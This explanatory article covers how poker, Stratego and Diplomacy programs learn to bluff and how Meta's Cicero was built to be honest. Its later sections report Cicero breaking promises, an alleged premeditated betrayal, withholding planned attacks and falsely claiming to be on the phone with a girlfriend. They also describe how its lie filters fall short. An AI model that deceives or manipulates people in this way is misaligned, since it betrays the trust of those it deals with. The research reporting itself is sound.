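These figures are already corrected for luck, for example by subtracting the expected value of being dealt a strong hand. The main result has a p-value of 0.028 on a test of whether Pluribus was winning at all. The size of its advantage is much less certain, since the 95% confidence interval around 48 runs from about −1 to 97. The combined result against Elias and Ferguson, a margin of 32 with a standard error of 15, supports the conclusion that Pluribus was the stronger player.

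The match against Loeliger took place after Brown and Sandholm had submitted the final version of their paper, and Facebook AI reported it separately. Many people considered him the best in the world at this form of poker. His loss was small enough to be luck, so the experiment does not show that Pluribus was better than him.

Training Pluribus's blueprint took eight days on a single 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours. Brown and Sandholm put the cost at about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. Libratus had needed around 15 million core hours, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019).

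### What the developers and professionals said about the bluffs

The professionals noticed how much the programs risked. In GeekWire's report on the 2017 match, Les described Libratus betting $19,000 into a pot of only about $2,000. People seldom make bets like that, but the arithmetic in the previous section allows for them. Nearly half of the bets at that size would be bluffs under the formula B/(P + 2B). Quartz reports that Pluribus also made big bluffs, and that Elias was trying to add them to his own game.

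The players also found the programs hard to read. Halfway through the match against Libratus, Kim said he felt as if it could see his cards, according to Nautilus. Ferguson, who co-wrote *The Endgame in Poker*, told Facebook AI that with Pluribus it was "really hard to pin him down on any kind of hand". Elias thought its main strength was its use of mixed strategies. He said people try to randomise in the same way, but most cannot do it consistently.

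Brown told BBC News, for its article *Pluribus*, that people think of bluffing as a very human trait but that it is "actually mathematical behaviour". When the program bluffs, he said, "it doesn't view it as deceptive or dishonest", because bluffing is just the way to make the most money.

Pluribus calculates its regrets only from chips won and lost, and it learns to bluff through the same update that teaches it to bet a strong hand. The calculation doesn't label either bet as honest or misleading. Pluribus has no concept of honesty, so it cannot view a bluff as dishonest, but its bluffs can still mislead the people it plays against.

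Park and colleagues define deception by behaviour and count Pluribus among their examples. They cite a video in which it made a large bet without the best cards and the professionals folded. They also describe Pluribus as the first superhuman program at heads-up (two-player) no-limit hold'em, but that was Libratus.

Pluribus takes account of what others could infer about its cards by calculating how its play would look to an observer who knows exactly how often it bluffs. Its strategy therefore does not depend on opponents misjudging how often it bluffs. They can know what share of its bets are bluffs and still be unable to tell which ones. The professionals had thousands of hands in which to study Pluribus, which never adjusted to them, but Les told Popular Science, for *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, that he had not found a way to exploit it.

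## How did DeepNash come to bluff at Stratego?

DeepNash learned to bluff by playing against itself, as Libratus and Pluribus did, without human game records. But DeepMind needed a new learning method, because the poker methods work only when there are fairly few possibilities for what each player is hiding.

### Why poker's methods did not carry over

Pluribus could plan for all 1,326 hands it might hold, but a Stratego player's pieces have about 10³³ possible arrangements. The search methods available in 2022 had to work out what the opponent might be hiding, and with so many possibilities that was hopeless. (Perolat and colleagues give the number of arrangements as 10⁶⁶ for each player, but that is the total for both players together.)

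Stratego's length was another obstacle. Libratus could calculate a new strategy for the last rounds of a poker hand, but a game of Stratego runs for hundreds of moves with no natural break at which a program could do the same.

Regret minimisation, the learning method behind the poker programs, was also hard to apply to Stratego because of the game's size. Researchers had managed to store the method's running totals for games with up to about 10¹⁴ decision points. Stratego's game tree has around 10⁵³⁵ nodes, 10¹⁷⁵ times as many as Go's.

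A neural network can estimate these totals instead. But only the average strategy is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium, and neural networks are hard to average. The developers would have to keep a copy of every past version of the network, or train another network to imitate them all, which would introduce errors. They wanted a method whose latest strategy would approach an equilibrium.

### Regularised Nash Dynamics

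Perolat and colleagues used a method called Regularised Nash Dynamics, or R-NaD. They illustrate it with matching pennies, a game in which two players choose heads or tails at the same time. The first player wins 1 from the second if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. In equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal probability.

Simple self-play tends to cycle through strategies in this game, as the bettor and caller did in the poker example. R-NaD prevents this by rewarding players for staying close to a reference strategy, which it updates from time to time.

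Each round begins by changing the payoffs. Suppose a player chooses action *a* with probability π(*a*), while the reference strategy would choose it with probability ρ(*a*). The opponent chooses action *b*, with probabilities π′(*b*) and ρ′(*b*). If the game itself pays the player *r*, the player now receives

*r* − η ln(π(*a*)/ρ(*a*)) + η ln(π′(*b*)/ρ′(*b*)).

The middle term penalizes the player for choosing an action more often than in the reference and rewards the player for choosing it less often. The last term adds the opponent's penalty to the player's reward and subtracts the opponent's bonus, which keeps the game zero-sum. The number η sets the strength of both terms.

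The players then adjust to these new payoffs until their strategies settle. They follow the replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary game theory:

dπ(*a*)/dt = π(*a*) × [Q(*a*) − Q̄].

Here Q(*a*) is what action *a* earns on average against the opponent's current strategy, and Q̄ is the player's average over all actions. Actions that do better than average become more common, and those that do worse become rarer. The strategies could circle the equilibrium for ever under the original payoffs, but under the changed payoffs they approach a single fixed point exponentially fast.

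This fixed point is usually not an equilibrium of the original game, because the penalties still affect it. R-NaD therefore uses the strategies at the fixed point as the new reference and repeats the process. Each fixed point is closer to the equilibrium than the last.

In the matching-pennies example, η is 0.2 and the first reference strategy for both players plays heads 99.9% of the time. The strategies settle with the first player choosing heads 89.6% of the time and the second 26.3% of the time.

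The first player seems to be making a mistake, since the second now plays mostly tails. In the original game, heads would lose 0.47 on average and tails would win 0.47. But the reference almost never plays tails, so tails carries a penalty of 0.2 × ln(0.104/0.001), or 0.93. Heads earns a bonus of 0.02. Both actions are then worth about −0.45, and the first player has no reason to change. (The last term of the formula adds the same amount to both.)

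In the next round, the reference plays tails about a tenth of the time, so the penalty for tails is much smaller. Perolat and colleagues report the result of the first round, and solving the same equations again gives the others:

| Round | First player's probability of heads | Second player's probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 89.6% | 26.3% |
| 2 | 47% | 39% |
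| 3 | 48% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |

A larger η makes each round settle faster and more reliably, but it also keeps the result closer to the old reference, so the method may need more rounds.

### From matching pennies to Stratego

DeepNash applies the same three steps, with the same value of η, to a neural network. The network receives the position, what the rules reveal about each piece, and the last 40 moves. It outputs probabilities for where to place each piece at the start, which piece to move, and where to move it. Training took 7.21 million learning steps, each using a batch of 768 self-play games. The reference changed every 10,000 learning steps at first and less often later.

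The developers added several rules by hand after training. The network gives every legal move at least a tiny probability, so it will eventually blunder in a long game, and an opponent can wait for this by moving pieces back and forth. One rule therefore discards moves with a probability below 3%. Another removes obvious mistakes by searching two moves ahead, and it affected fewer than 1.5% of DeepNash's turns on Gravon.

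One of the added rules affects bluffing directly. The network's input includes a record of what the opponent could deduce about DeepNash's pieces. For example, a piece that has moved cannot be a Bomb or the Flag. The record covers only what follows from the rules, and leaves out what a sensible player would infer from a piece's behaviour. A human who sees an unknown piece pass up a safe chance to capture an 8, for example, will conclude that it is not the 10.

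The developers added a rule that made DeepNash draw a few inferences of this kind about both sides' pieces. They found that the rule helped mostly by keeping better track of what humans had learned about DeepNash's pieces, and that it prevented "some types of inconsistent bluffing". So although DeepNash learned to bluff through self-play, it needed some help to keep its bluffs believable to people. The rule made no significant difference when DeepNash played a version of itself without the hand-written rules.

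### Results against people and programs

DeepNash won 42 of its 50 ranked matches on Gravon over two weeks in April 2022. This placed it third in both the site's 2022 ranking and its all-time ranking, which covers games since 2002. It also played eight other Stratego programs and won at least 97% of its games against each, although it had not trained against any of them.

The Gravon ranking makes DeepNash look closer to the best human players than it was. According to Sokota and colleagues, most players had left the site by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents were far below the top human level. They also did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness to exploit repeatedly.

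Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked on DeepNash, expected it to do very well at a World Championship. In demonstration games at the 2023 event, it won 19 and lost 9, but it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

### DeepNash's bluffs

Perolat and colleagues describe three bluffs from the Gravon matches. In the best known, DeepNash used a Scout, one of the weakest pieces in the game, to chase a piece that it knew to be an 8. The opponent could not see what was chasing it. DeepNash had already lost its only 9, so its strongest piece, the 10, was the only one left that could capture an 8 and survive. The opponent apparently decided that the pursuer was the 10 and led it towards the Spy, which could have captured a 10. The Spy attacked the Scout and lost, which removed the main threat to DeepNash's 10.

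DeepNash also bluffed with a strong piece. It moved its hidden 10 in a way that the opponent seems to have read as a weak piece pretending to be strong, perhaps a Spy approaching the opponent's own 10. The opponent attacked with an 8 and lost it. DeepNash gained from its 10 because the opponent had to allow for a bluff, as happens with a winning hand in poker.

In the third case, DeepNash moved a hidden Scout close to the opponent's 10, as a player might with a Spy. A few moves later, DeepNash's 7 captured a 5. The 5 could have taken the Scout and revealed that it was not the Spy, so the capture also kept the bluff going.

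DeepNash also gave up material to keep its pieces secret. In one position it could have captured a 6 with its 9, but that would have revealed the 9 to its opponent. The network gave the capture zero probability and chose at random among three other moves. Perolat and colleagues think it probably valued keeping the 9 hidden more than capturing the 6.

In another match, DeepNash sacrificed pieces including a 7 and an 8, and in the process located the opponent's 10, 9, one 8 and two 7s. The opponent still had every piece ranked 7 or higher. None of DeepNash's remaining pieces had been in a battle, and only two had moved. The network valued the position at 0.403 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about a 70% chance of winning, and DeepNash won.

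DeepNash's starting positions are also hard to predict, since it can generate billions of them. It nearly always puts the Flag on the back row and often surrounds it with Bombs, but it occasionally leaves the Flag unprotected. De Boer and other experts approve of this because an opponent who can't be sure the Flag is behind Bombs will find the endgame harder.

The developers picked these episodes to illustrate what DeepNash can do, and they did not measure how often it bluffed or how often a bluff worked. The opponents' thoughts are inferred from their moves. Measuring a bluffing rate would require counting honest threats too, just as the rate in poker is the share of all bets that are bluffs. The closest equivalent in Stratego would be how often an unknown piece chasing an 8 is weaker than it appears. Without such a count, the episodes show that DeepNash could bluff successfully, but not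 whether it bluffed at close to the right frequency.

### Stronger programs since DeepNash

Ataraxos, the program that beat Pim Niemeijer in 2025, also learned Stratego entirely from self-play. The work appeared in *Nature* in September 2026 (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*).

Like DeepNash, Ataraxos learns with a penalty that keeps its strategy from changing too abruptly. Part of this penalty pulls its choice of moves towards random legal play. The pull is strong early in training, when the program makes large changes, and weakens as the changes get smaller. When Sokota and colleagues weakened it too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then lost most of its randomness, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

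Ataraxos also solved the problem that had led DeepNash's developers to give up on search. A second network, trained on self-play games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples many likely arrangements from this network and plays out its candidate moves against them, up to 40 moves ahead. It then uses the average results to adjust its move probabilities. Because it samples a limited number of arrangements, it doesn't have to go through all 10³³ possible arrangements.

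The whole system cost less than $8,000 to train, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. The new system learned from about 160 million finished games, while DeepNash needed 5.5 billion. Visitors to the 2025 World Championship played 40 games against it and won two. A version for Barrage Stratego, a faster variant with eight pieces a side that calls for more bluffing, won all four of its 50-game series against three of the world's top four players.

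Ataraxos's match against Niemeijer was a better test than DeepNash's games on Gravon, because Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos and DeepNash have never played each other. When Sokota and colleagues proposed a match, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

Sokota and colleagues report deceptive play only as players described it. The players said Ataraxos uses some bluffs less than humans do and others that humans consider far too risky. They also found its pieces unusually hard to identify from the way they moved. As with DeepNash, there is no measured rate of bluffing. One of the developers told Zewe that the right amount of bluffing is hard to work out because "the more you bluff, the more your opponent expects it". The 20 games are public in AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* and would be a good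 place to start counting bluffs.

Programs have also surpassed people at other games with hidden information. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, which relies heavily on search and is superhuman at Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only part of the board.

A program for the online strategy game Generals.io needed neither search nor a changing reference strategy. Each player starts with a base called a general, builds an army and tries to capture the opponent's general. Players see only the squares they own and those next to them, but a scoreboard shows each side's total land and troops. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network for seven days on four graphics processors. It received 1 for a win and −1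 for a loss, plus a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. An untrained network almost never finds the enemy general by chance, so training started with the two generals a few squares apart and gradually increased the distance.

The program finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month run on the public site. It won 189 games and lost 67 against the player the community regards as the best ever, and won 32 and lost 18 against the other top-rated human.

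Generals.io players have many chances to deceive. Straka and colleagues mention feints that draw the defender to the wrong side, and armies that travel unseen to attack a general from behind. But they describe these as features of the game and report no case of their program doing either. The program's results are evidence that simple self-play can master a game where deception is useful, but we can learn little from them about how much the program deceives.

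### Can such a program intend to deceive?

Perolat and colleagues say that they use words like "deception" and "bluffing" for convenience, because a human observer might naturally describe the behaviour that way. DeepNash has no explicit model of its opponent's beliefs and does not calculate which hidden pieces the opponent is likely to have. On each turn, the network converts the position into move probabilities. Apart from the check for blunders, DeepNash does not look ahead, so it had not planned the Spy's capture when its Scout began to chase the 8.

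The opponent's likely mistake is still part of the reason for the move. In training, DeepNash played copies of itself that could not see its pieces. If chasing an 8 with a Scout worked, that was presumably because the copies sometimes had to treat the Scout as a possible 10, and training then made the move more common. Similarly, hoverflies have yellow and black stripes because birds mistake them for wasps, though the flies do not plan to fool anyone.

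A network might also learn to represent things that its designers never built in. Straka and colleagues found a possible example in their Generals.io program. They studied one of the network's attention heads, which are components that determine what information the network combines. They divided the map into 64 blocks and checked which block this head focused on most. After the two sides had met, but before the program had seen the enemy general, the head focused on the block containing the general on 32% of turns and within one block of it on 79%. Random guessing would give 1.6% and 12%.

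The head seems to track where the general is likely to be, but the experiment did not test whether the program uses this information to choose its moves. Tracking what the opponent *believes* would be much closer to what people mean by intending to deceive. DeepNash's developers did not look for either kind of representation in its network.

Ataraxos comes closer to planning a bluff. When it plays out a candidate move, it uses its own network to choose the opponent's replies, giving the network only the information the opponent would have. A Scout's advance can therefore score well because the simulated opponent retreats from it or sends a Spy to attack it. Ataraxos then becomes more likely to make the move because of how a deceived opponent would respond. Like Pluribus's, though, its calculation does not label any move as deceptive.

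## How was Cicero built to be honest?

Meta's developers designed Cicero to tell other Diplomacy players what it actually planned to do. Libratus, Pluribus and DeepNash had no such constraint, because they played without words and their training treated a bluff like any other good move. A Diplomacy program has to talk, and Cicero learned how from the messages of human players, who sometimes lie.

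The developers seem to have at first considered letting Cicero deceive other players. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes Adam Lerer, one of the developers, on why they "abandoned" deception. One reason was that Cicero was bad at judging how much a lie would harm later cooperation. Screenshot Media's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* reports that early versions were outright deceptive, so the researchers added filters to make the program lie less.

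Cicero's final design separates planning from talking. A strategic module chooses Cicero's orders, a language model writes messages based on those orders, and filters check the messages before Cicero sends them. Bakhtin and colleagues published this design in the journal *Science*.

### One turn, from the board to the orders

In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero plays France and is fighting England, although both would do better if they stopped. Cicero has just offered to end the fight so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. When England replies, Cicero goes through these steps:

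1. A model that imitates human players reads the board, the recent orders and the conversation. It gives a probability for each set of orders that a player might submit.
2. A planning algorithm adjusts these probabilities, because players are more likely to choose orders that benefit them. It considers Cicero and one other player at a time, since the others cannot react to a private conversation.
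3. Cicero chooses the orders that do best against the predicted play, with a small preference for orders that fit its conversations.
4. Cicero forms an intent for its next message, made up of its own chosen orders and a set of orders for the recipient. For the recipient, it looks at orders that the player might plausibly give and picks the ones that help Cicero most.
5. The dialogue model writes candidate messages based on the board, the conversation and the intent.
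6. The filters reject candidates that make no sense, contradict the intent or would hurt Cicero's position. Cicero sends one that passes.
7. Cicero repeats the process as more messages come and go. When time runs out, it submits the orders it chose most recently.

Cicero, playing France, can change its moves in response to England's reply. If England agrees to leave the English Channel provided that France's fleet also withdraws, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will leave. Cicero then withdraws its own fleet as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an English attack, keeps its armies on the coast and sends its fleet against Edinburgh.

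In a third version, England agrees to leave but also asks France to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place, because moving them would leave it too vulnerable.

### Matching words to plans

The dialogue model started as a general language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The team trained it further on games from the website webDiplomacy. The full collection had 125,261 games, of which 40,408 included conversation, with about 12.9 million messages.

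A model that only imitated these messages would also imitate the lies in them. The team therefore trained Cicero to write each message from an intent, which required them to label every human message with the orders it implied.

The orders that players submitted would have been poor labels for their messages. If Germany promised to stay out of Denmark and then attacked it, labeling the promise with the attack would teach the dialogue model that players who plan to attack Denmark promise not to. Cicero would then make the same false promise whenever it planned such an attack. A player who sent an honest message can also change plans later in the turn and submit different orders.

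The team trained a separate model to infer what each message implied. To find turns in which a player had probably lied, they used a dialogue model to estimate how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be at the start of the next turn. They removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores and trained the new model to predict orders from the remaining conversations.

To label a message, this model used only the conversation up to that point. The team also added invented messages in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders. The model therefore predicted what the players would do if they had just reached an agreement and meant it.

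The label on Germany's false promise is now a plan in which Germany stays out of Denmark. The lie is still in the training data, but the dialogue model learns it as an honest description of that plan. During a game, the strategic module supplies Cicero's real plan. If that plan includes an attack on Denmark, a promise to stay out does not match it.

The labels were accurate in a small test. On 194 messages that the team had labelled by hand, the predicted orders included the right ones 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method. Removing the probable lies raised that figure from 93% to 97%.

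Two expert players then rated messages that three versions of the dialogue model had written for 126 game situations. Both experts were on the team, but they did not know which version had written each message.

| What the dialogue model used | Messages that fit the board | Messages that fit the plan | Messages of notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
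| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

These figures are for messages before filtering. The experts chose the situations because they were interesting, so the 7% rate of messages that did not fit the plan may not be typical of a whole game.

Cicero chooses a single set of orders before it writes a message, whereas the poker programs randomise. The developers did this to keep its messages consistent with its moves. They write that basing messages on the orders Cicero intends to submit "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate".

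They also acknowledge that an honest message can warn a player that Cicero is about to attack, and that the dialogue model has few examples to learn from when the plan is hostile, because people rarely announce their attacks.

### Predicting what other players will do

Cicero could not rely only on the model that imitates human orders, because other players could manipulate it. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) gives the example of a player who writes, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" In human games, a message like this usually follows a real agreement, so an imitation model might leave Paris even if it had agreed to nothing and the move was a blunder.

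The team found a case like this in testing. The imitation model, playing England, gave a 94% probability to moving an army by sea to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed. The model now gave an 85% probability to Belgium.

Cicero's planning algorithm, piKL, corrects for this by assuming that players want to do well but also tend to play as people usually do. It assumes that each player tries to maximise

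*U*(π) = *u*(π) − λ *D*(π‖τ).

Here π is the player's policy, meaning the probability of each possible set of orders, and *u*(π) is the player's expected value given how the others are likely to play. The human-like policy τ comes from the imitation model. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart:

*D*(π‖τ) = Σ π(*a*) ln(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)).

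The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. DeepNash trained with a similar penalty, but for departing from its own earlier strategy instead of from human play.

The algorithm improves its predictions over many iterations. In each one, it works out the value *Q*(*a*) of every set of orders *a* against the other players' current policies. It then gives *a* a probability proportional to

τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

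and averages the results with those of earlier iterations.

Suppose England has promised to withdraw. The imitation model gives a 90% probability to withdrawing and 10% to attacking, but attacking is worth 0.02 more to England. If these values stay fixed, the predicted chance of an attack depends on λ:

| λ | Predicted chance that England attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 45% |
| 0.001 | Almost 100% |

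It is uncertain how strongly a player will put gain before habit, so Cicero mixes six values of λ between 0.001 and 0.3, scaled according to how uncertain the position is. When a player promises certain orders, Cicero treats those orders as more likely, but lowers that estimate if the player has a strong incentive to break the promise. It does not try to detect lies directly.

The expected values come from a neural network trained through self-play, with a similar penalty for departing from human play. The network receives the board and recent orders as input but no messages, because simulating conversations throughout training would have required an enormous amount of computation. As a result, it cannot distinguish an attack that breaks a promise from one that Cicero had never ruled out.

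### How much a promise weighs

Cicero chooses its own orders by a similar rule. It picks the set of orders *a* with the highest value of

*u*(*a*) + λ ln τ(*a*), where λ = 0.003.

In this formula, τ(*a*) is the estimated probability that a person in Cicero's position, after the same conversations, would submit the orders *a*. If Cicero has promised to support an ally, τ will usually be high for supporting the ally and low for attacking it.

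Suppose these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.01. The penalty for the betrayal, compared with keeping the promise, is

0.003 × ln(0.9/0.01) = 0.003 × ln 90 ≈ 0.0135.

Cicero keeps the promise if the betrayal would gain it less than this, and breaks it if the betrayal would gain more. If keeping the promise has an expected value of 0.2, for example, the totals are:

| Cicero's option | Expected value | λ ln τ | Total |
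|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 0.200 | −0.0003 | 0.1997 |
| Betrayal that gains 0.010 | 0.210 | −0.0138 | 0.1962 |
| Betrayal that gains 0.015 | 0.215 | −0.0138 | 0.2012 |

Cicero would reject the first betrayal and carry out the second.

The values are expected final scores. An outright winner gets 1 and everyone else gets 0. If nobody wins outright, the players share a total of 1. The average score across the seven players is therefore always 1/7, or about 0.143, and the penalty of 0.0135 is about a tenth of that.

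The penalty is small compared with what a successful attack can gain. In the online league where Cicero played, each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held. Suppose a game is about to end with Cicero on 8 of the 34 centres and the others on 6, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3. Cicero's score would be 64/184, or 0.348. If it takes a centre from an ally who has 5, its score rises to 81/192, or 0.422. The gain of 0.074 is more than five times the penalty, so even a one-in-five chance of success would justify the attack if failure didn't lower Cicero's score.

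Because the penalty is logarithmic, it also grows slowly as a betrayal becomes more unusual. If people would betray an ally in this position one time in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the penalty rises by only 0.007. A firmer limit is that Cicero compares only about 35 sets of orders for each player, chosen largely by the probability the imitation model assigns them, and it cannot carry out a betrayal that is not among them.

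Bakhtin and colleagues kept λ, the weight of the penalty for departing from human-like play, low so that Cicero could choose a different move when the one people would probably make was poor. Cicero's preference for matching the conversation mostly matters when several options have similar values. In a Reddit question session, a developer using the team's account, MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero "always tries to maximize its own score", apart from this penalty.

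The formula also measures how usual a betrayal would be, which is not quite the same as whether it would break a promise. The imitation model learned from games in which people break their word, so the penalty is smaller in situations where people often do so. If the imitation model gives a probability of 0.6 to keeping a promise and 0.3 to breaking it, the penalty is only 0.002.

### Where the design leaves honesty open

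Mike Lewis, another of the developers, wrote in a comment quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* that all of Cicero's messages "correspond to actions it currently plans to take" but that it sometimes changes its plans. If the design works as intended, Cicero never bases a promise on orders it has already decided against. This rules out premeditated deception about the current turn, but Cicero can still break a commitment if its plans change.

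#### Plans that change after a message

Suppose Cicero promises to support Austria, and then a message from Russia makes a different move look better. Cicero switches to that move. The promise remains in the conversation and still affects τ, but Cicero keeps no separate list of its commitments and has no rule requiring it to tell Austria.

*We need to talk about Cicero*, another LessWrong essay, criticizes the developers for not making clear how long Cicero's actions have to match its words. In practice, the two have to match only when Cicero writes the message.

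The link between Cicero's messages and its plans was slightly looser in the league, where players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. So that Cicero could respond quickly, the team used a separate machine for each of its six conversations and another to update its orders. If a message arrived from Russia while a machine was writing to Austria, that machine did not start again, so Cicero's message to Austria could reflect an outdated plan.

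#### Promises about later turns

Cicero plans strategically only for the current turn. The intents that guide its dialogue model also include orders for the next turn or so, to help it discuss the future, but these orders come from a model that imitates people. When Cicero offers support for next year, the offer reflects what a person in its place might plan, and Cicero itself has no plan to keep or break the promise.

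#### Contradictions that pass the filter

The dialogue model sometimes writes messages that don't match the intent it was given, so Cicero checks each candidate message against its planned orders for the current turn. It estimates the probability of those orders before and after adding the message to the conversation. If the message lowers the probability by more than 0.005, Cicero rejects it. A promise to leave Denmark alone should fail this test when Cicero is planning to attack Denmark.

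The team tested the filter on 1,013 messages from an early version of Cicero, 20 of which contradicted the intent. The filter caught 13 of the 20 (65%) and also rejected 24% of the other messages. With so few contradictions to test on, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The team also used these messages to choose the filter's cut-off, so it may perform worse on new ones.

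Cicero sent an average of 130 messages per league game, according to Meta AI. If the test rates held in those games and no other filter removed any contradictory messages, about one message per game would still have contradicted the plan behind it.

Some of Cicero's errors concern its past messages rather than its plans. In a test game against one of the developers, Cicero played Austria and asked Italy to move a unit into Venice. Cicero later objected to the move, and Italy pointed out that Cicero had suggested it.

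A separate group of 16 classifiers checks for this kind of mistake and other nonsense. The team trained them to tell human messages from deliberately corrupted ones, such as a message with the wrong city. In a test they caught 83% of nonsensical messages, and in the league they rejected about half of the dialogue model's messages.

#### Silence about an attack

Another filter estimates how each message would affect Cicero's prospects. Cicero predicts how the recipient would respond to each of eight candidate messages and calculates how well its planned orders would then do. If the gap between the best and worst results exceeds a threshold, Cicero discards the three worst messages and chooses at random among the rest. The team set the threshold so that this would happen about 15% of the time.

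Bakhtin and colleagues added this filter to stop Cicero from revealing plans that the recipient could use against it. If Cicero is about to attack Germany in Denmark, telling Germany so would probably lead it to defend Denmark, so the filter would tend to discard the message. The intent filter should discard a false promise not to attack. But a friendly message about Russia could pass both filters and leave Germany as unprepared as the false promise would have.

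Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion who worked on Cicero, told Vice that Cicero did not volunteer information without a purpose but was usually honest when a player asked it something directly. He said Cicero had learned this on its own, although the filter the team designed also encourages this behaviour.

Goff also said that Cicero did better even when it openly announced its attacks. If so, the filter may have been less necessary than the team expected. In the team's own test, experts who had a preference preferred the messages the filter accepted to those it rejected 62% of the time.

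#### Honest parts and a deceptive whole

The writer Gwern, quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, argues that honesty is "a system-level property, not a part-level property". Cicero might honestly propose an arrangement because it leads to positions with a high expected value. Those positions might be valuable partly because they leave the ally exposed, and Cicero could attack later without having planned to.

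Cicero's design allows this. It chooses which orders to suggest to its partners by how much those orders help Cicero, and its value network learned from games in which players could profit by turning on each other. Gwern describes Cicero as trained end to end, but the essay points out that this is not quite right, because the dialogue model did not take part in self-play. Cicero could still learn such a habit from how it values positions, although its training did not reward the dialogue model for messages that set up a betrayal.

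### The league results

Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Bakhtin and colleagues report that it scored 25.8% on average, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

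The developers did not tell the players that one of their opponents was a program, because people might treat a known bot differently. In earlier experiments without conversation, some players had tried to identify the program to attack it. The team told everyone after the experiment ended. No message during the games suggested that anyone had noticed, although one player afterwards voiced a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts.

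Talking helped Cicero cooperate. The team compared Cicero's final orders with those it would have given at the start of each turn, before any conversation. Cases where one player supported a move that another actually made rose from about 2.1 to 2.6 per game, compared with 3.5 for the human players.

Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that they reached human-level play by making Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Goff told Vice that Cicero performed better when it did not lie. The league was not a test of this claim, because it included no dishonest version of Cicero.

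The team's simulated games do not settle the question either. Against six programs that imitated human players, Cicero averaged 32.0%, and a version without intents or filters averaged 35.5%. The imitators responded more to the number of friendly messages they received than to the content, and the version without filters could send more of them. Against six copies of the full Cicero, the version without intents or filters averaged 14.5%, almost exactly an equal share among seven players.

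Later games suggest that Cicero's strength lay mainly in its tactics. It won 20 of the 24 games that *More Victories, Less Cooperation* describes. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. In separate games among copies of Cicero, the ability to talk made little difference to how many supply centres a copy gained.

The developers' claim that Cicero is honest is mainly about how it produces its messages. In the Reddit session, MetaAI_Official acknowledged that Cicero does not always do what it has discussed with a player, but maintained that "it does not intentionally lie". The developers' tests measure whether Cicero's messages fit its plan when it writes them, not how often its final orders matched its promises. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* later compared Cicero's orders with its promises and detected broken commitments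 in 0.76% of its messages to people. Park and colleagues have used records of Cicero's games to argue that it did deceive people.

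## Did Cicero deceive the people it played with?

Cicero broke promises to people, some of whom had believed it. Its developers deny that it ever set out to betray anyone. It wrote each message from its current plan, which should rule out planned betrayal.

Park and colleagues went through records of Cicero's games and concluded that it was "an expert liar" that planned at least one betrayal in advance. They released a preprint in 2023 and published the paper in the journal *Patterns* in May 2024. Peter Park told the press that Cicero had learned to be "a master of deception", according to the New York Post's *Meta’s AI system ‘Cicero’ learning how to lie, deceive humans*.

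### Four episodes

The most serious accusation comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, off England's east coast, then told England that it would help defend the North Sea if anyone invaded. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that the two of them were ready to attack.

In the same game, Cicero and England agreed on a demilitarised zone, an area both players promise to keep their units out of. Cicero soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. An agreement like this normally lasts several turns, but Cicero plans only the current turn, so the promise matches its plan as long as it isn't moving into the zone that turn.

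Park and colleagues also describe a game in which Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human playing Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then betray Austria.

That explanation could be accurate, since Cicero predicts other players' moves and may have predicted a Russian attack. But it is weak evidence of why Cicero attacked. Cicero's intents contain orders but no reasons, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its ability to explain its actions. The dialogue model may have produced the kind of excuse that human players give after a betrayal.

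In the last episode, Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes during a game. When it came back, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie and suggest that the lie may have helped Cicero by making the player trust it as a fellow human.

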